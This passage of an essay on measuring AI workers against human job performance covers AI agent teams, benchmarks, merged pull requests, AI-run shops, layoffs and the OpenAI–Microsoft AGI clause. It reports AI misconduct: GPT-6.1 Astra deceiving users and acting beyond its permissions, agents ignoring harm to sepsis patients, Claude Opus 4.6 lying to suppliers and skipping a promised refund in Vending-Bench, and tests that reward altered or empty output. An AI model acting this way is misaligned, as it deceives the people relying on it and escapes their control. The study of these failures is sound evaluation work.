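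To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on patient data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Agents sometimes ignored the harm, explained it away or left it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have long studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

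Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference shrank to about 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues ran a regression across the models that accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. The AI that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

A second assignment, to build a news recommender, gave weaker results. Teams again did worse on safety, this time by 3 to 17 points, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains what happened with the sepsis program well, but it is not a general law of AI teams. All five models also came from Anthropic.

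The coder agents in the sepsis teams may all have done their assigned parts competently, so an evaluator who graded each part separately could have given every agent high marks even though the resulting program missed many more patients. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within one's assignment is often sensible, since an agent that takes initiative without permission can also cause harm.

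Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent. These measures made checking the whole program an assigned task. An insurer could do the same by instructing an AI agent to check every price list, though the insurer can only assign checks it thinks of in advance.

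The comparison also depends on whose goals count. The teams' programs missed more patients but generally cost less, so someone who cared only about the budget would have preferred them. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard because they regarded it as what an informed, well-aligned decision-maker would do. Their criterion is a value judgment, though a reasonable one when a missed case is fatal.

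### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had become worse at being honest with users about what it had or hadn't done and at staying within what it was permitted to do. She said it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in the model.

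An insurance agent with the same faults might write excellent proposals but change a client's policy without asking and falsely claim to have phoned a family. Rotundo and Sackett would call the change and the false claim counterproductive if they were voluntary. That condition separates misconduct from honest mistakes in people, but it is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows quite what would make an AI's behaviour voluntary. An evaluator can compare the AI's account of its actions with the computer's log without settling that question.

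The case also suggests that the general factor found in people's performance may be a poor guide to AI. GPT-6.1 Astra was more skilled but less honest than its predecessor. This is only one model, and OpenAI chose which predecessor to compare it with. But the results from the AI teams also suggest that the factor may not carry over, since Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest safety gap on one assignment and the smallest on the other.

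OpenAI's decision resembles the judgement of the managers who gave the most weight to misconduct. A company that cared more about output might have released the same model, just as some managers would have kept the skilled agent who misbehaved.

### Whether an AI worker would need these behaviours

A defender of purely task-based evaluations could argue that much contextual performance exists only to manage human colleagues. Offices value workers who encourage others, settle quarrels and treat people fairly. If AI agents replaced the whole staff, this work would be unnecessary, and a measure that left it out would not be deficient.

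We can test the argument by asking whether, with no human employees left, the insurer or its clients would still be worse off if nobody did a particular activity.

| Behaviour | Would it still matter with no human colleagues? |
|---|---|
| Putting up with small annoyances | Hardly at all |
| Attending company functions | Only if clients or other outsiders attend |
| Helping an overloaded colleague | Less, if the insurer can run more copies of the AI |
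| Training new recruits | In another form, such as leaving clear notes on each client |
| Reporting an error in the price list | Yes, because clients would still pay the wrong price |
| Obeying rules when nobody is watching | Yes |
| Reporting truthfully what work was done | Yes, as long as anyone relies on the report |
| Asking before exceeding one's authority | Yes |

The argument holds for the first two rows, partly holds for the next two, and fails for the rest. The sepsis teams are strong evidence against its broadest version because they had no human members and still needed someone to look beyond their own assignment.

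It also assumes that no human colleagues remain. An AI that replaces one agent in a branch of twelve has eleven human colleagues, who will notice if it never answers questions or if it takes the easy clients. Most job-equivalence definitions compare an AI with people in current jobs, where staying on good terms with colleagues is still part of the work. An evaluator should therefore specify whether the AI has to work well with the office's current staff or only produce what the office produces.

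More contextual performance isn't always better, even for people. *Job Performance* describes Hunt's 2002 finding that citizenship behaviour may do as much harm as good in jobs with rigid rules, such as those of steelworkers and barge deckhands, where initiative can cause accidents. *Exploring the dark side of organizational citizenship behavior*, by Bolino, Klotz and colleagues, reviews research on when such behaviour does more harm than good.

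In the AI cases, the coder agents often took too little initiative, and GPT-6.1 Astra took too much. An evaluator can't score either kind of error without knowing what the worker had permission to do. If an insurer's AI agent notices a wrong price, the insurer would want it to report the error and hold back the affected proposals, but probably wouldn't want it to rewrite the company's price list by itself.

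## Output counts, test suites and earnings

Counting results seems to measure job performance without relying on anyone's opinion. Two clerks who add up an insurance agent's premiums should get the same total, even if the agent's managers disagree about whether the agent showed too much initiative. According to Schmitt (1984), industrial psychologists routinely said they preferred "objective" criteria, such as productivity or promotions, and then settled for ratings. Gottfredson adds that workers and unions may accept counts more readily than ratings, because people often suspect raters of bias or incompetence.

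Speed is another reason researchers who test AI count. A computer can check thousands of programs overnight, while an expert grading for GDPval needs more than an hour for one comparison.

### What affects a count besides the worker

Gottfredson notes that critics have long found production records and sales figures both deficient and contaminated. Psychologists call it opportunity bias when equally good workers get different results because they had different chances.

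Territory is the usual example, but equipment and colleagues also affect sales. An insurance agent sells more with software that fills in half of each proposal, or with an assistant who passes on every promising phone call. Luck matters too, especially when the count is small. Suppose two equally good agents each sell 25 large policies in an average year, and the sales come at random. The standard deviation of each agent's yearly total is √25, or 5, and the two totals will differ by seven or more in over a third of years. A manager who saw only one year's figures would probably think one agent was better.

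An insurer can correct for differences between territories by comparing each agent's sales with the local average. But if it gave its best agents the best territories, the local average is high partly because those agents are good, so the correction underrates them.

No correction can account for work that leaves no record. When an insurance agent advises a family not to buy a policy it doesn't need, the sales figures are the same as if the agent hadn't worked.

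### Why neither ratings nor counts can settle the matter

If counts and ratings both measured job success well, they would agree closely. Heneman (1986) combined 23 studies that had both supervisors' ratings and results such as output or sales, and found an average correlation of only 0.27 after correction for measurement error. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer, Johnson and colleagues, 1995) reports a corrected average correlation of 0.39 from 50 samples. By these figures, ratings and results share 7 to 15 percent of their variance.

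The correlation between supervisors' ratings and output counts depends partly on the form of the rating. Heneman found that it was higher when supervisors compared workers with each other instead of with a fixed standard, and when researchers combined several ratings instead of using one overall rating. Bommer and colleagues found much closer agreement when the rating and the count covered the same thing, such as the quantity of work. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because supervisors consider parts of the job that nobody counts.

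It is tempting to treat the count as the truth and the 0.39 as a measure of how bad supervisors are. But the same correlation could arise in at least three ways:

- Sales measure job success perfectly, and ratings correlate 0.39 with it.
- Ratings measure job success perfectly, and sales correlate 0.39 with it.
- Sales and ratings each correlate about 0.625 with job success and have nothing else in common (0.625 × 0.625 is about 0.39).

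The correlation alone can't show which of these is right, and an insurer has no third measure that it knows to be better than both.

Hoffman, Nathan and Holden (1991) studied 212 maintenance, mechanic and field service workers and found that a set of five cognitive ability tests predicted supervisors' ratings and production quantity about equally well. An employer choosing a hiring test might therefore make the same choice with either measure. That doesn't make the measures interchangeable for judging a worker, because the tests could predict one part of performance that supervisors notice and a different part that affects production.

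### What happens when people are paid for the count

Counting output can also change the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a worker who divides their attention between several activities, only some of which the employer can measure.

In a simple version, an insurance agent is willing to work 40 hours a week for a salary and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The insurer asks for 20 hours of selling and 20 of looking after existing clients, and the agent has no reason to refuse. Then the insurer adds a commission on sales. Each hour moved from client care to selling now earns the agent extra money and is no more work, so the agent spends all 40 hours selling. With a larger commission, the agent might work 45 hours, but would still spend all of them selling.

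If client care matters enough, the insurer would do better to pay no commission, even though it can measure sales accurately. The model's result was surprising because economists had usually expected employers to reward whatever they could measure. It depends on sales and client care competing for the agent's time, and it would be weaker for an agent who cares about clients for their own sake.

Training can affect an AI agent much as commission affects an insurance agent. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes the tests, training strengthens whatever behaviour passes them, and the reward does not favour clear code that a colleague could maintain. Like the insurance agent, an AI company that wins customers with benchmark scores has a reason to spend its limited time on the abilities that benchmarks measure.

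*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this worry to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task falls faster than the cost of having people check it, so companies increasingly use output that "satisfies measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent". This is a theoretical prediction, but people who test AI-written software can already look for the same fault on a small scale.

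### What a test suite can miss

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of software and check the results. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines the test suites in APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks chosen for their economic value.

In one task, the AI has to write a script that copies users.csv, a list of users, to a dated location in simulated cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the copy with the original. To see whether this mattered, Hua and colleagues ran the benchmark's own reference solution and three faulty scripts, then added a check that compared the rows.

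| What the script uploads | The six original tests | The added check |
|---|---|---|
| Every user in users.csv | Pass | Pass |
| Five made-up users | Pass | Fail |
| Only the first user | Pass | Fail |
| Every user, with scrambled email addresses | Pass | Fail |

An employer who asked for a copy of the list would find the last three useless. In another task, the AI must archive records from a customer support system. A script passes all 14 tests if it never opens the system, uploads a table with headings but no rows, and reports that it archived zero records.

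Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks in the benchmark's section on connecting different services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything in the main deliverable that should have come from the source data. In 10 they checked some of it, and in 3 they checked none. A deliverable with altered data could therefore pass every test in 13 of the 25 tasks. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently, agreed on 21 of them (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73), and then settled the rest. They confirmed the fault by running faulty scripts in two tasks and relied on reading the test code in the others.

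The audit doesn't show that any AI invented users or left out rows. A model that passed these tests may have copied every record correctly, but its score isn't evidence that it did. Averaging over many such tasks wouldn't remove the problem, because the gaps are mostly in one type of work. Of the 13 tasks with incomplete tests, 11 require a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully tested tasks require a single record or value. An AI that makes mistakes with long lists could therefore do well on this benchmark but badly as a records clerk. Hua and colleagues want benchmark makers to report separately what the work must deliver and what the tests check.

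The same omission occurs when a benchmark checks only the final answer. Hua and colleagues describe a task from OfficeQA Pro that requires comparing inflation-adjusted American defence spending in two years. The AI is supposed to find the figures in a collection of Treasury documents, but it gets full credit for the right number even if that number came from its training data.

Memory is a problem for test suites too. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve Python projects. According to Epoch AI, the AI receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and the tests that accompanied the human's fix determine whether it succeeds. The fixes are public, so models can see them in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the human's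 fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gottfredson discusses this kind of contamination as a problem of test security, since people do better when they know the questions in advance.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In software projects, a proposed change, called a pull request, is considered finished work once maintainers merge it into the main code. Merges are easy to count, but each one depends on a maintainer's judgement.

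For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they would have accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes. So work that one maintainer has approved has about a one in three chance of being rejected by another, much as supervisors disagree about employees.

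METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent of the human baseline. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the automated tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

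The adjustment is exact only if maintainers sometimes refuse good changes but never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 68 percent of good changes and 10 percent of bad ones, and 40 percent of a model's changes are good. They would then accept 33.2 percent of its changes (0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 10). The adjustment would raise that to 49 percent, above the true 40 percent, so the real gap between tests and maintainers would be larger than 24 points.

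Some of the refusals were about style or the project's conventions, which another maintainer might enforce less strictly. In other cases the change broke something else in the project or didn't solve the original problem, even though it passed the tests. Those cases are better evidence that the tests were deficient.

The human programmers and the AIs worked under different conditions. The programmers had usually revised their fixes after comments from reviewers, while each AI had one attempt, but the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests in the AIs' work. METR also expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and the newest model it studied was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The 24-point gap therefore shows that the two criteria can differ widely, but it is not an estimate of the gap for models released in late 2026. METR found some sign that the gap was growing over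 time, but this trend largely disappeared when it counted only models that had been the best available at the time.

A refused change can still save a programmer work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined a small set of larger changes written by AI and estimated that those which passed the tests needed 26 more minutes of work on average before they could be merged. The original programmers had taken about 1.3 hours. Scoring such a change as a complete failure or a complete success would either understate what the AI had done or hide the work that remained.

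Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build the maintainers' standards into an automated benchmark. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. An AI scores zero if its change has any of these faults.

One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test would pass, but the warnings could break apart if someone later changed the function. The maintainer had listed this flaw as a reason to refuse the code.

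When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives a score of zero to runs in which the AI unfairly used the internet, for example by looking up a solution, and that Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

FrontierCode is less deficient than a test suite that checks only behaviour, but it relies on the judgement that counting was supposed to avoid. A maintainer decides which faults are disqualifying and how much weight to give the others, and an AI grader judges some of the style.

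### Counting real merges

Researchers can also count how many pull requests from AI agents and from people are accepted in real projects. This count has the same problem as an insurance agent's sales figures, which depend partly on the agent's territory. Acceptance likewise depends partly on the project and the kind of change submitted.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares nearly 200,000 pull requests from humans with about 39,000 from AI agents, all involving code that sets up servers and other computing infrastructure. Projects merged 78.9 percent of the human pull requests. The table shows the percentage-point difference between agents' merge rates and the human rate, before and after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

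| Pull requests | No adjustment | Adjusted for size, software tool and month | Also compared within the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's involvement not disclosed | +8.5 | +6.2 | −4.0 |
| Agent's involvement disclosed | −2.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |

Undisclosed agents appear to do better than people overall, but they do worse when compared within the same project. An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen. A lenient project merges 92 percent of changes from people and 88 percent from agents, while a strict one merges 60 percent from people and 56 percent from agents. People send half of their changes to each project, and agents send 90 percent of theirs to the lenient one. The overall merge rate is therefore 76 percent for people and 84.8 percent for agents, although the agents' merge rate is 4 points lower in each project.

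Comparing people and agents within the same project removes differences in strictness between projects, but the two may still work on different problems. This comparison also doesn't explain why disclosed agents do worse than undisclosed ones. Reviewers may distrust work they know comes from an AI, or the people who disclose an agent may use it for harder changes.

Human help affects the count too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 717 agent pull requests. Some rejections resulted from the project's workflow or had no recorded reason, so they provide little evidence about the agent's ability. Some successes included reviewers' feedback or changes the reviewers made themselves. Giving the agent full credit for such a success is like crediting a salesperson with a deal that the branch manager closed.

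A merge is also only an intermediate criterion, because faults can appear later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10 percent of human merges needed a fix, about 15 percent of agent merges would. Almost nothing at the time of merging showed which merges would need a fix. The agent that wrote the original change also supplied about 70 percent of the fixes, but counting merges would include both the faulty change and its repair as successes.

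### What money measures

Earnings seem to be a suitable measure for the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work". For *SWE-Lancer* (2025), Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,488 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. A model "earns" the price of each job it completes successfully. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-earning model when the benchmark was released, earned about $400,000.

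The model's earnings are test results weighted by price, and nobody actually paid it. Automated tests, which professional engineers had checked, determined whether its programming work succeeded. In other jobs, the model had to choose the best of several proposals, and it succeeded if it made the same choice as the original manager. The dollar total therefore has the same faults as the tests and the manager's judgement.

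Prices have an advantage as weights because clients set them for their own reasons, so researchers didn't have to guess how much each job mattered. But they also let a few jobs dominate the score. The jobs ranged from $50 to $32,000, so the most expensive one counted as much as 640 of the cheapest. A price depends not only on the work's difficulty and usefulness, but also on how urgently the client needed it and how many freelancers were available. Once an AI can do a $1,000 job for $5, clients will probably stop paying $1,000 for it, though the model's score would still count the job at the old price.

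### Businesses run by AI agents

Profit reflects more of a job than a test suite does, since a manager who orders badly or annoys customers will usually lose money. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, started with a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent begins with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is the value of its cash and unsold goods at the end.

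Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. Every run starts with the same money and location, so neither can explain why one model does better than another. Chance and inconsistency still have a large effect, since Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. One attempt by one person is also far too little to establish how well people do.

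An agent can increase its profit through conduct that an employer would not want. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record on the second version of the benchmark, turning $500 into about $8,000 on average. The model had also lied to suppliers to get better prices, and had promised a customer a refund that it never sent, which increased its score. A real shop might later lose customers or be sued over such behaviour, but a simulation includes those consequences only if its designers added them.

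In a real shop, more of the profit depends on things other than the agent. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. Much of the loss was Claude's fault, since it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. But those customers worked for an AI company, and some enjoyed testing what they could get out of Claude. Andon Labs staff did the physical work, such as restocking. A shop on an ordinary street would have had fewer customers testing the agent and perhaps less demand for metal cubes.

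If Claude had made a profit, it would have been hard to know how much credit it deserved, because an office full of curious employees is a good location and free help lowers costs. Profit also depends on starting money. If two equally skilled agents each make 20 percent on their stock, the one that starts with $500 will earn $100 and the one that starts with $5,000 will earn $1,000. Dividing profit by starting money corrects for that difference, but not for the poorer shop's greater risk of going bankrupt after a single bad order. To find out whether Claude was a better shopkeeper than a person, Anthropic would have had to give a person the same shop, money and help, preferably several times.

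### Giving every candidate the same start

People who test AI can restore the files, tools and budget to their original state before each attempt. Personnel psychologists could seldom do anything like this. They could give insurance agents the same work sample for an hour, but no insurer can give twenty agents the same town in the same year. If AI testers give human workers the same setup, they can also remove most of the opportunity bias from the comparison between AI and humans. In the pull request data, sending every AI agent and every person the same problems from the same projects would have prevented the misleading 8.5-point lead.

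Repeated runs also reduce the effect of luck. If the standard deviation of an AI agent's profit across runs is $1,000, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of $200. An insurer would need 25 years of results to measure a human agent's profit as precisely, and both the agent and the town would change in that time.

Starting every model from the same point doesn't always give them an equal chance, since one may have seen the task in training, and it doesn't reduce deficiency. Every candidate in the APEX-SWE task received the same users.csv file and faced the same six tests, so each could have passed by uploading a single row. Hua and colleagues could write the one extra check needed to detect this because they had read the instructions and noticed that none of the tests compared the lists.

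## Layoffs, hiring and profit as evidence of replacement

Under a more literal criterion, AI has matched workers once employers replace them with it. This is attractive because employers judge the AI with their own money at stake, so nobody has to recruit graders or write tests. For example, an employer who paid for a copy of a customer list and got back a single row would soon notice, whatever tests the copying script had passed.

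But replacement depends on whether an AI is worth its price, which is a different question from whether it works as well as a person. Suppose an insurance agent costs $80,000 a year. An AI agent costs $10,000, plus $15,000 a year to install and supervise, and it brings in $40,000 less than the human because it loses clients who need careful advice. The insurer still gains by making the change:

gain = agent's pay − price of the AI − cost of switching − value of the work lost

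gain = $80,000 − $10,000 − $15,000 − $40,000 = $15,000

The insurer also has a branch in a country where an agent costs $20,000. Suppose the AI does the job there exactly as well as the agent. Replacing the agent would save $20,000 and cost $25,000, so the insurer keeps the agent, even though it gave the job to an inferior AI elsewhere.

Under some definitions, an AI could count as AGI without replacing many workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, for example, permits an AI that costs up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. At that price, an AI could outperform excellent professionals in every office job, but few employers would have a reason to buy it.

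### What else moves the decision

Pay is one of several factors in an employer's choice. The table gives examples of how each could mislead someone who treated replacement as a measure of performance.

| Influence | Replacement by an inferior AI | No replacement by an equal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Agents are expensive, so a cheap AI pays even if it loses clients | Agents are cheap |
| Demand | Sales fall, and the insurer cuts agents it would otherwise have kept | Cheaper advice attracts so many clients that the insurer needs its agents too |
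| Interest rates | Costly debt forces the insurer to cut its payroll quickly | Costly loans put off the investment in new systems |
| Law | A higher payroll tax makes people more expensive | A licensed person must approve every policy |
| Liability | The software supplier agrees to pay for the AI's mistakes | The insurer would have to pay for them and can't predict how much |
| Customer taste | Clients care more about a quick answer than a good one | Clients want to talk to a person |
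| Management fashion | Investors expect every company to use AI | A manager's status depends on having a large staff |

Demand can keep people employed even when AI takes over most of a job. If AI did 90 percent of an insurance agent's work, each agent could serve ten times as many clients. An insurer that attracted ten times as many clients would need as many agents as before, while one that only doubled its clients would need a fifth as many, even though the AI performs equally well at both.

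Managers may also keep people for reasons of their own. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports eight such reasons from the political writer Richard Hanania, including having "people to boss around" and someone to share the blame. Hanania's list is an argument and isn't based on a survey, so it doesn't show how common these motives are.

AI can cause layoffs without doing any of the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, says that AI is taking the money for people's roles whether or not it is taking the jobs (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). If an insurer dismisses ten agents to pay for computing, it has cut jobs because of AI, but the agents' clients may simply get less attention.

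### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made one of the best-known claims that AI had taken over a job. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25 percent fewer repeat enquiries, and settled their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

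These figures were unusually detailed and covered quality as well as volume. But comparing the times is fair only if the AI and the human agents dealt with equally hard questions. Suppose two-thirds of the questions were simple and took a person five minutes each, while the rest took 23. A person answering all of them would average 11 minutes. If the AI answered only the simple ones, in two minutes each, it would be two and a half times as fast as a person on the same work (5 ÷ 2), but comparing the raw averages would make it seem five and a half times as fast (11 ÷ 2).

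The figure of 700 was also an estimate of workload, but Chum (2026), in the Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"), treats it as a count of people who lost their jobs. Many of the agents who answered Klarna's customers worked for outsourcing companies, so Klarna could reduce their number by ordering less work. Some may have moved to other clients.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost when it organised customer service, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely in flexible shifts so that customers could always reach a human. Its launch figures had given little sign of the problem. A satisfaction score averages over everyone who answers the survey, so many customers with easy questions can outweigh a few whose payment disputes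 nobody resolves.

Klarna kept using the AI after this, although many people took the episode as proof that it had failed. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at launch. Chum wrote in August 2026 that Klarna had learned it needed experts for complicated cases. The AI therefore still did most of the work, but people handled the cases where mistakes are hardest to correct.

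Anyone who used replacement as the criterion would have concluded in 2024 that AI matched customer service agents and in 2025 that it didn't, although Klarna's assistant had probably improved in between. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear efficient. Its record is good evidence that AI could handle most of the chats at a standard the company was willing to accept, but not that AI could do an agent's whole job, which includes the complicated cases.

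### Payroll records and young workers

One company's decision may be peculiar to that company, so economists look at many employers together. The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It uses measures of how far AI could affect each occupation to compare employment in more and less affected occupations for workers of different ages.

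They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that employment of older workers in customer service, an exposed occupation, held steady or grew.

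The 19 percent gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19 percent of these young people. Suppose employment in both groups started at 100. If employment in less exposed jobs rose to 110, employment in exposed jobs would be about 89 (110 × 0.81). If employment in less exposed jobs rose to 130 instead, the number of young people in exposed jobs would also have grown, to about 105.

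The earlier version of the study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), helps rule out some other explanations. They found a relative decline of 16 percent after controlling for shocks to individual firms, so the result would not be explained by firms hiring less in every occupation, for example after losing a big customer. The decline persisted when they left out technology firms. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work rather than helping people do it, as we would expect if AI were responsible.

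These controls make AI a plausible cause of the gap, but they are weaker evidence of how well AI performs. AI may match a 23-year-old agent but not a 45-year-old one. Or employers may find it easier not to hire people than to dismiss them, so any reduction in staff affects young workers first. Or experienced agents with AI may now do the simple work that once went to juniors. The payroll records are consistent with all three explanations, but only the first would mean that AI alone does the job as well as a junior agent.

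### Counting layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The count includes a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, the changes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results would lead us to expect.

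The count is small for a country where employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone. It also depends on what companies choose to say. According to Challenger's firm, announced cuts that employers blamed on AI reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. A decline in AI's ability to do office work can't explain a 97 percent drop in five months. Companies may have finished a round of restructuring, or found that blaming AI no longer pleased investors.

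Using its own model, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The layoff count averages about 5,000 a month over its 42 months. The two figures need not match, because the model estimates a net effect that can include hiring that never happened.

Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) cites contrary evidence from a European Central Bank survey, which found that companies using AI heavily were more likely to add staff. But Goldman found weaker job growth in the non-manufacturing industries that had adopted more AI. Both findings can be true. If an insurer uses AI to win clients from its rivals, it may hire 20 people while the rivals dismiss 50, so employment rises at that insurer but falls across the industry. Growing companies may also have more money to spend on AI, so AI may not have caused their hiring.

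Total employment is even harder to interpret, because AI creates jobs as well as removing them. Goldman estimates that, since 2022, construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 more than if they had followed the overall construction trend. These jobs exist because companies expect AI to be useful, so their growth doesn't show whether AI can do an insurance agent's job.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

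OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong financial reason to agree on a test for AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but those rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the companies' contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. The contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

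A court would have had trouble applying those words, and a later agreement reportedly added a dollar figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability" to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this requirement supplemented the Charter's wording and did not replace it. The figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors, and the companies had not published the agreement.

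Profit is easier to audit than performance at most economically valuable work, but it is a poor measure of that performance. A company with 250 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month takes in $60 billion a year. If it kept a sixth of that as profit, it would make $100 billion in ten years, perhaps without its product doing anyone's whole job. If several companies each built an AI that could do every job, competition might push the price down until none of them made much profit.

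The word "ability" also removes much of the advantage of counting profits, because someone has to forecast the profits a company's systems could make instead of adding up those the company has made. If the Charter's wording still applied, someone also had to judge how the AI compared with people.

Fortune (2025) reports that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was said to worry about a premature declaration. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that month, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

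The panel addressed the objection that OpenAI was judging its own work. Aguilera Briones argues that a standard isn't wrong just because its author profits from a particular verdict, but that the author's interest makes it less suitable as a public standard. Independent experts would have had less to gain, but they would still have needed a way to measure "most economically valuable work", which the announcement didn't provide. Experts who agreed that an AI wrote better insurance proposals than most agents might still have disagreed about whether it could do an agent's job.

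Microsoft and OpenAI never reported using the panel. In February 2026 they jointly stated that the contractual definition and process had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced a changed agreement, under which its licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

That announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder also reported that the deal eliminated it. OpenAI's president said in September that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft, which supports this reading.

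Fixed dates are much easier to enforce than a claim about most human work, because anyone can check whether the year is 2030. Microsoft said that the changes would give both companies more predictability. They may have abandoned the test for reasons other than the difficulty of measuring AGI, since they renegotiated several other terms at the same time, including Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. But two companies with capable lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a definition, reportedly a profit threshold, and then a panel before settling on fixed dates.

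### How far employers' decisions can be trusted

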